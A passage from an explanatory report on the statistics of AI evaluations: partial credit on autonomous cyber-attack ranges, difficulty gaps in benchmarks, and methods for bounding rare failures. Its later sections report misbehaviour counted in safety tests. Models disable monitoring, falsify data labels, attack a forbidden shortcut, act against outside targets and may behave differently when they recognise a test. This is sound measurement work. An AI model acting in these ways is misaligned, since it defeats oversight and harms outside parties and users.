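On this crude model, Opus 4.6 would fail all ten attempts only about 9% of the time, so a complete success would have been no surprise. Partial credit therefore did give warning, but not much, because the two models were only about two months apart.

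The warning was also ambiguous. The average of 16 could have come from a model that failed at random points, in which case a small improvement would soon produce complete attacks. It could just as well have come from a model that always stopped at the same obstacle, which later models might have taken a year to get past. The open model GLM-5.2, for instance, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute cautions that such a record doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

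With only ten runs per model, chance can strongly affect the results. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success probability anywhere from 11% to 60%. Under the same crude model, the gap of six steps between the two averages is only about 1.2 times its standard error. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The change from three to six could easily be due to chance. However, the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

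Other evidence suggests that progress really did speed up in April. The institute also gives models many short hacking tasks and estimates how long a task they can reliably complete. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better on this measure than the earlier trend implied, and the institute called their results some of the largest jumps it had seen. A pass-or-fail score made the change look more abrupt than it was, but graded measures also rose quickly.

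The number of steps a model completes depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. A model that stops at step 22 may have been able to continue with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance across a range of token budgets, because newer models make better use of long runs and a single small budget can hide that advantage.

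The change was starker on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a success probability as low as 78%, but even 78% would be a very large change from a model that never succeeded.

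A separate set of tests suggests a less abrupt improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a benchmark of complete attacks on which the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On another benchmark, which uses real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had substantial hacking ability despite scoring zero on Zero Energy.

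The conditions on Zero Energy favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks on real companies, but they don't explain the gap between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages.

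Zero Energy also has no planted attack route, which makes it more realistic but makes partial credit harder to award. An evaluator can't list 32 steps in advance if the model has to find its own route. The evaluator could instead give credit for results that almost any successful attack would need, such as control of an administrator's account.

Evaluators could also start some runs partway through a task. If a model always gets stuck at step 12 of The Last Ones, its runs provide no information about how it would do on the next 20 steps. Starting it at step 13 would show whether step 12 is the only obstacle to completing the attack or one of many. This approach also makes it cheaper to estimate small probabilities of success. If an attack has three stages and a model passes each stage one time in ten, it would complete the whole attack about once in a thousand runs, and a thousand runs would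 cost about $85,000 at Opus 4.6's price. A few dozen short runs of each stage would be enough for a rough estimate. The estimate would be too high if the model's own earlier actions, such as setting off an alarm, tended to leave it in a worse position than the one the evaluator had prepared.

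## Missing difficulty levels in a benchmark

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 50 primary-school questions and 50 research problems. A model that masters the whole secondary-school syllabus between two releases will still pass the first 50 and fail the other 50. Its score stays at 50% because the benchmark has no questions at the level where the model improved. Adding more questions of the same two kinds would shrink the standard error, but the score would still not change.

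### Putting models and items on one scale

To find such gaps, evaluators need a measure of difficulty. The share of models that fail an item isn't enough, because it also depends on how capable those models are. Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, estimates ability and difficulty together. Its one-parameter version gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the success probability is

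P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The model's chance of passing a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, the model passes 73% of the time, and if its ability is three units higher, 95%.

Imagine a benchmark with 50 items at difficulty −4 and 50 at +4, and a model whose ability rises from −1 to +1:

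| Item difficulty | Success before | Success after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4.1 |
| 0 (no items in the benchmark) | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| +4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4.1 |

The score rises from 48% to 52%, an increase that would fall just short of statistical significance if each version were run once. But on medium tasks, the model has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding.

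*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the use of item response theory into two phases. In the first, calibration, a group of models answers the questions and a program finds the difficulties that best fit the results. In the second, evaluators use those difficulties to estimate the ability of new models from fewer questions.

### The largest gap

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, worked out what a gap in difficulty can hide. They sort the items by difficulty and rescale them so that the easiest is at 0 and the hardest at 1. The largest gap, G, is the greatest distance between two neighbouring items.

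Now suppose that a model improves by at least some fixed amount throughout a range of difficulty of width w. An evaluator runs the old and new versions k times on every item and applies a statistical test with a false-alarm rate of α, say 5%. Let Π(w, k) be the highest chance of detection that any such test can guarantee, wherever on the scale the improvement lies. Sun and colleagues proved that

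- if w ≤ G, then Π(w, k) = α for every k;
- if w > G, then Π(w, k) approaches 1 as k grows.

In the worst case, no statistical test can reliably detect an improvement that is no wider than the largest gap in difficulty between items, however often the evaluator repeats the items. The proof places the whole improvement inside that gap, which leaves the success probability on every existing item unchanged. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would then report an improvement 5% of the time, whether or not one had occurred.

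A range of difficulty wider than the largest gap between items must contain at least one item, and enough attempts at that item will reveal the change. With 30 items and an improvement of 20 points, the bound in the proof guarantees an 80% chance of detecting the change if each version attempts every item about 720 times, although fewer attempts would probably be enough.

### What the worst case assumes

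In the worst case, the model improves at every difficulty inside the gap and at none outside it. The one-parameter formula rules this out, since any rise in ability raises the success probability on every item. So Sun and colleagues' theorem allows for improvements that are impossible under the formula they use to locate the items.

If the formula were exactly right, a moderate gap would do little harm. Suppose a benchmark's difficulties run from −3 to +3 and its largest gap is 0.158 of that range, or 0.95 units. A model with an ability in the middle of the gap would pass the item at the lower edge 62% of the time and the one at the upper edge 38% of the time. Its success rate on both items would still be sensitive to changes in ability. Fisher information, a measure of this sensitivity, equals p(1 − p) in the one-parameter model, where p is the success probability. For these two items, it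 would be only about 5% lower than for an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability. How much gaps matter in practice therefore depends on whether real improvements are concentrated in a much narrower range of difficulty than the formula implies.

The theorem also assumes that attempts are independent, and that difficulty is a single scale on which a model does equally well on any two items at the same point. A model that learns geometry but no algebra breaks the second assumption. If every question on a benchmark were about algebra, the model's progress could go unnoticed even if the benchmark had no difficulty gaps.

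*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one scale might be adequate because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text, so a single ability may dominate their results. Sun and colleagues found that, on 21 of 25 benchmarks, the one-parameter model did better by a standard criterion than a version that also lets items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Most of their attempts to fit two or three separate abilities didn't produce stable estimates, so the data can't show that one ability is enough.

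A single difficulty scale may not hold across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same items in different languages and found average rank correlations of only about 0.48 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.47 on MMLU. Noise in the difficulty estimates probably explains part of the disagreement, but difficulty levels missing from the English version of a benchmark may well be present in a translated version.

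### Gaps in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks in seven fields. For most of these benchmarks, 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters attempted each item between 4 and 32 times. For four benchmarks of AI agents, the researchers used existing results from a public leaderboard.

In eight of the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap was at least 0.10, a tenth of the difficulty range. Small benchmarks will have large gaps even if their difficulties are spread at random, so the last column of this table gives the average largest gap that random spreading would produce. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

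| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Expected from random spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.217 | 0.11 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.165 | 0.03 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.158 | 0.14 |
| Logic puzzles with five objects | 250 | 0.128 | 0.02 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.119 | 0.14 |

The largest gap in difficulty in AIME 2025 is about what we would expect from any 30 questions, whereas HumanEval's is nearly five times as large as we would expect for its number of questions. Developers often use the AIME questions to monitor training, and the five largest gaps in AIME 2025 together cover almost half of the difficulty range.

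These figures are uncertain. Sun and colleagues put the standard deviation of the largest gap at 0.017 to 0.041, so a benchmark at 0.119 could easily be below 0.10. The difficulty estimates are also coarse. In the one-parameter model, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many attempts at it succeed. Twelve models made four attempts each at every HumanEval problem, and 48 attempts allow at most 49 different estimates. Part of HumanEval's gap may come from the spacing between these possible values instead of a shortage of problems. The AIME questions had 384 attempts each, so their estimates are much finer.

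### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark also has nothing above its hardest item or below its easiest. A model whose ability is three units above the hardest item passes it 95% of the time, and a further unit of ability raises that rate by only 3 percentage points. Researchers call this compression a ceiling effect near 100% and a floor effect near zero. The largest-gap measure leaves out these gaps at the ends of the scale, because the rescaling puts the easiest item at 0 and the hardest at 1. MATH-500, with a largest gap of 0.058, could still be far too easy for a new model.

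Repeated attempts help more at the ends of the score range than inside a worst-case gap in difficulty. PassUntil showed that they help when success probabilities are close to zero. They can't help when mistakes in the answer key keep the highest possible score below 100%.

*SimGuide* (2026) measured how a ceiling weakens a benchmark as models improve. It made the same five comparisons between methods on three models, using a benchmark of how well agents follow a user's preferences. The benchmark separated the methods in all five comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B, in three on GPT-4o and in two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of the six methods had perfect scores on most tasks.

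In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. When the leading models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, they call it stagnation, and a better generation of models may end it. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated, and saturation was more common among older benchmarks.

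That share depends on how they estimate noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of items with its square root. A 500-item test counts as having 22 items. This makes its standard error almost five times as large, so close scores are more likely to count as tied. Their index also measures only how tightly the top five scores cluster, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

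### Humanity's First Exam

When models reach a benchmark's ceiling, designers usually write harder questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead wrote questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and made the scoring stricter. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. At least three of four people had answered each original question correctly, and at least one AI model had made a mistake on it.

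Eighteen models attempted each prompt six times. From these results, Kelly and colleagues calculated the usual single-try score and a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers each of the four prompts in a family correctly in four out of four tries. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
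|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The strict measure separates models whose scores were bunched near the ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4. The margin of error on that lead also grows, from about 3 points to 9 if we treat the two scores as independent. The comparison therefore becomes more informative, but by much less than the wider lead suggests.

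A model can get a low strict score even if it answers each question consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a prompt correctly four times out of four almost as often (97.5%) as it did once (97.8%). It failed about 2% of the prompts nearly every time, yet passed close variants of them. If its errors had fallen at random on individual answers, it would have got only about 70% of the families entirely right. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes passed.

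The variants also show how hard it is to judge difficulty by reading a question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all models, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 at the other three prompts combined.

Human accuracy is a poor guide to which questions models find difficult. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The two groups answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so only the order of the types is comparable. Still, an evaluator who relied on human judgement to fill a gap in difficulty could easily add questions of the wrong difficulty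 for models.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the 86% figure does not measure everyday reliability. But it shows that a high score on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model does on easy tasks.

### Adding items

Sun and colleagues' remedy, BenchFill, has a language model write new items for a gap:

1. The program takes the midpoint of the gap as its target and finds existing items of similar difficulty.
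2. A language model rewrites them, for example by changing a chessboard puzzle from 8 × 8 squares to 9 × 9.
3. A second model checks the answers, and the 12 calibration models attempt each valid new item to establish its difficulty.
4. The best candidates become the starting points for the next round, up to a limit of eight rounds.
5. Human experts check the item closest to the target before it joins the benchmark.

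On eight benchmarks, adding three items to each reduced the sum of the three largest difficulty gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%, compared with 35% for three perfectly placed items and 18% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget. The selected items' estimated difficulties were on average within 0.005 of their targets, but this is probably optimistic because the program used the same noisy estimates to choose the items.

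Adding items at a missing difficulty level does not guarantee that the overall score will show gradual change. BenchFill added three items to a 385-item benchmark of Chinese university entrance questions. If a model's probability of success on one of those three rose by 50 percentage points, the overall score would rise by 0.13 percentage points. To detect the improvement, the evaluator would have to score that item separately and repeat it many times.

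The researchers also tested whether adding a single question could reveal a hidden gain. They lightly trained three models to improve around one difficulty gap in AIME 2024, 2025 or 2026, and had each model attempt every question 32 times before and after training. The original 30 questions showed no significant gain for any model. Adding one BenchFill question made all three gains significant, while adding one question from the simpler method made none of them significant.

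The published averages imply that success rates on the three added questions rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points. In the last case, the model went from never solving the added question to always solving it, but gave only two more correct answers in 960 attempts at the 30 original questions. A change this sharp is much closer to the theorem's worst case than to the smooth curve of the one-parameter model. It could also occur if the training examples closely resembled the added question, because the model would then have learned to solve that type of problem rather than problems of that difficulty in general. Testing the model on several new questions of the same difficulty but on unrelated topics would distinguish between the two explanations.

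### Choosing items adaptively

The other remedy keeps the existing items but gives each model those suited to its ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrowed the idea from computerised school tests, in which a correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. They use the two-parameter version of item response theory, which multiplies θ − b by *a*, a measure of how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining item with the most information, *a*²p(1 − p). The model's final score is its estimated ability instead of a percentage.

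Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks on results from 102 models, then followed six other models through training. They judged each method by how well it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark, how much the results jumped between successive checkpoints, and how steadily they moved in one direction during training.

| Measure | 50 random items, percentage correct | 50 adaptive items, ability | Full benchmark, percentage correct |
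|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank (lower is better) | 15.2 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Variation between checkpoints (lower is better) | 19.1 | 6.5 | 23.8 |
| Correlation with training progress (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Fifty well-chosen items therefore did slightly better than the full benchmark at predicting ranks and tracking progress. Their advantage in variation is harder to interpret, because the full benchmark oddly looked noisier than even 50 random items from it. The measure divides a model's jumps by its total gain over training, so a few models that hardly improved may dominate the average.

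Adaptive testing also delayed the point at which scores stopped showing improvement. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's percentage score levelled off for the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising. The program also rarely picked mislabelled questions, because they tend to separate models poorly. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

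If none of the 102 calibration models solved an item, their results don't show how hard it is, and all such items get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all 102 soon reaches these items, where the scale can no longer measure its progress properly. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise refitting the scale regularly. Sun and colleagues calibrated most benchmarks with only 12 models, while *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a project that used more than 5,000 sets of results.

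A badly chosen scale can even reverse a trend. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale to all six benchmarks, the estimated ability of a model called Amber-6.7B rose during training, although its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was falling. The pooled scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend, which hid the decline. Fitting a separate scale to each benchmark avoided this.

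Adaptive testing makes better use of the items around a gap, but it can't detect an improvement that lies entirely inside the gap, because there are no items there to choose. Adding items can fix that, but it takes work to write, calibrate and check them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches by choosing adaptively from a calibrated bank and generating new items when a model falls outside the bank's range. The method uses nine reference models to estimate the difficulty of the new items, so at least one of the nine must be able to solve them occasionally.

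## Rare failures that a test records as zero

A benchmark can have items at every level of difficulty and still miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. An evaluator who tests 1,000 prompts will probably see no such failure and record a zero. The record would look the same if the failure happened once in a billion uses, or never.

### Detection limits

Chemists face this problem when they look for traces of a substance. They can wrongly claim that it is present or wrongly claim that it is absent. The online metrology vocabulary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, uses both errors to define the detection limit as the value at which the probability of falsely claiming absence is β, given a probability α of falsely claiming presence.

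In a safety test, the "substance" is a type of failure and its amount is the failure rate. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts and reports a type of failure as present if it occurs at least once. If the marking is perfect, α is zero. With β at 5%, the detection limit is a failure rate of 0.3%. Below that rate, the test has more than a 5% chance of finding no failures, so finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

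Marking errors raise the detection limit, the lowest failure rate that a test can reliably detect. If an AI judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe model will get at least one flag in 63% of tests with 1,000 answers. To keep the chance of wrongly reporting failures in such a model below 5%, the evaluator would have to ignore results with three flags or fewer, which raises the detection limit to about 0.7%. Having a person check every flag avoids this, but it doesn't recover the failures that the judge misses.

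### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it to judge reported complication rates of zero when n is above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10%, compared with an exact answer of 9.5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

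The bound is an upper limit on the plausible failure rates, not an estimate of the actual rate. Zero failures in 1,000 trials fits a rate of one in a billion slightly better than a rate of one in 2,000, but is consistent with both.

### From a test to ten million uses

Suppose a new version of a model fails ten times as often as the old one:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
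| Chance of no failures in 1,000 trials | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Expected failures in 10 million uses a day | 10 | 100 |
| Trials for a 95% chance of at least one failure | 3 million | 300,000 |

A 1,000-prompt test will almost certainly record zero failures for both versions, even though users will experience 90 more a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect this to be common, because so many people use language models that events unseen in testing are likely to become prominent.

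Even in 300,000 trials, a single failure would not show that the rate had risen, since the old version would produce at least one failure 26% of the time. Raising the alarm only at two or more failures works better. This rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time if the rate is still one in a million, and detects the tenfold increase about 80% of the time. If nobody knows the old rate, the developer has to test both versions.

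After release, the new version reaches 300,000 uses in about 43 minutes. A developer that monitors real use can therefore detect the increase within hours if the monitoring identifies the failures, but by then some users will have been harmed.

### Zeros in a system card

A system card is a developer's published report on its safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last step of every task with simulated tools, and an AI monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, and severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

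The card also includes a test by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which a model could falsify data labels during a research task. In some runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The upper bounds below follow from the published counts.

| GPT-6 Astra's results | Count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 4 | 0 of 54,218 | 0.0055% |
| Severity 3 or above | 34 of 54,218 | 0.083% |
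| False labels, harm not explained | 17 of 10,000 | 0.25% |
| False labels, harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% |

The simulation provides good evidence that GPT-6 Astra improved at severity 3. It received 34 flags at that level or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference is nearly four times its standard error. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, so the simulation can't show which is safer at that level. The upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's rate of severity-4 actions is about one task in 18,000, which would mean about 550 such actions a day at ten million tasks a day. If the monitor would catch only half of them, the bound doubles. OpenAI reports that only false alarms and synthetic tests have triggered this level, so nobody knows how well the monitor would recognise a real case.

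The zero in Apollo's test is more informative because we can compare it with a non-zero rate. At the rate seen without the explanation, 20,000 runs would have produced about 34 false labels. Chance can't plausibly account for a drop from 34 to none, so the explanation almost certainly changed the model's behaviour in this test.

Another table in the card lists 0.0% for several kinds of misbehaviour in workplace tests, including destructive actions, without giving the number of runs. An entry of 0.0% could mean no failures in 300 runs, with an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, or four failures in 10,000 runs, with an upper bound of 0.09%. The second result would be much better evidence of safety.

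A report of zero failures should give the number of runs and the upper bound on the failure rate, as in "0 of 54,218 tasks; 95% upper bound 0.0055%". It should also state how many distinct prompts the runs used and what share of known failures the judge catches.

### Sampling from a less safe model

PassUntil, which repeats an item until the model succeeds, could measure a rare failure in the same way, but the number of attempts grows as the failure gets rarer. Importance sampling needs fewer. The evaluator makes an altered version of the model that fails often, samples answers from it, and reweights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

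(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in 10. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to write it. The original model's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 550,000 attempts for the same precision.

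Real gains are smaller, because the weights vary from answer to answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made altered models by adding a "harmful" direction to the original model's internal activity. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But the check is weakest for the rarest failures, because they compared their estimates of harmful answers with only 10,000 direct samples per request, which would contain about one failure at that rate.

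Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature zero, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling.

The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. If half of the original's failures take a form that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate and very occasionally far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the altered model to produce the failure, but restrain it when a few samples start to dominate the weights. For one family of events with probabilities from one in ten million to one in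 a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computing used for training. The estimates were still rough. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability on average, or a factor of about 16.

Fine-tuning a model to make a failure rarer shifts its word probabilities away from that failure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse this shift and continue past the original model until failures are common. In their main example, the model has to compare two passwords without leaking information through the time it takes. About 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures either before or after fine-tuning, so the test couldn't show whether fine-tuning had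 helped.

At a suitable amplification, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The word probabilities in those failures show how quickly the failure rate changes with amplification, so the researchers can extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model's failure rate. They also compute a reweighted estimate from the same batch. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 marked answers. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a nearly straight line as amplification decreases. Reweighting doesn't need that assumption, but its estimates were sometimes far off when failures took several forms.

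Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but periodically shift effort to unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal state. Special methods can also return zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches for prompts that trigger a failure, often finds none for the rarest targets. The paper proposes a score for estimators that stays finite when an estimate is exactly zero.

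Most of these methods need access to the model's weights, internal state or full word probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. Researchers have also tested them mainly on small models and short answers. Reweighting gets harder as answers get longer, because an answer's weight is the product of one factor per token.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Importance sampling has to produce failures in order to count them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use near misses to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be when a model handles many more prompts than the developer tested. Their procedure has four steps:

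1. For each test prompt, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n prompts.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this straight line for the upper tails of many distributions. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from −6 to −5, and if the line holds, it will shrink by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is about 10⁻⁴·² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻³·⁵, or one in 3,000, for the worst of 100,000.

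Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

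In a smaller test with real sampled answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful output from up to 500,000 prompts, each answered once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky.

They assumed that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Even then, a small test can lack a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. The line would then describe only the common prompts and could be much too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of a reply that began with an offensive word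 for all eleven models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the model to reduce the error in the forecast from test to deployment. They block changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In their two main experiments, a password-guarding game and a simulated maze with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. The approach presumably works best for kinds of rare input that the training set contains, so the forecast could still be wrong for a new kind of attack.

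Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. They combined importance sampling with extreme value theory and accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen rewordings of harmful requests. However, the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for a thousand times as many prompts.

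### Errors that remain in a larger sample

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and come from the same source as real use. If an evaluator asks 100 questions 100 times each and sees no failures, the bound of 0.03% applies only to the average failure rate on those questions. A sample of 100 questions can't rule out that the model always fails on up to 3% of all questions, and repeating the same ones would never reveal those failures.

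Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the request in 25 ways, the estimated chance for the worst rewording was 19%. People who want a harmful answer can try many wordings, so their chance of getting one can be much higher than the average over ordinary prompts.

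GPT-6 Astra's results differed sharply between two similar tests. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not show that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary. In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. More runs of OpenAI's test would have lowered the upper bound on how often GPT-6 Astra attacks the shortcut, but would not have revealed this behaviour.

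A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Astra always behaved well in those tasks, only the other 90.4% would count, and the upper bound for severity 4 would rise from 0.0055% to 0.0061%. In Apollo's tests the share reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting, and the same adjustment would roughly double an upper bound. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

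These adjustments cover only cases where the model writes that it recognises a test. If it recognised every test without mentioning it, the bound would not apply to real use. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model that believes nothing is real may be more careless than usual. In the coding simulation, visible recognition doesn't explain the improvement at severity 3, because GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags among tasks where neither model showed signs of it.

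### When a rare failure is worth measuring

To show with 95% confidence that N uses will produce no more than F failures on average, an evaluator needs 3N/F trials without a failure. At ten million uses a day, confirming a limit of 100 failures a day takes 300,000 trials, and confirming a limit of one a day takes 30 million. If a trial costs one cent, these tests cost $3,000 and $300,000. At $85 per attempt, the price of the long hacking test described earlier, the smaller test would cost $25.5 million.

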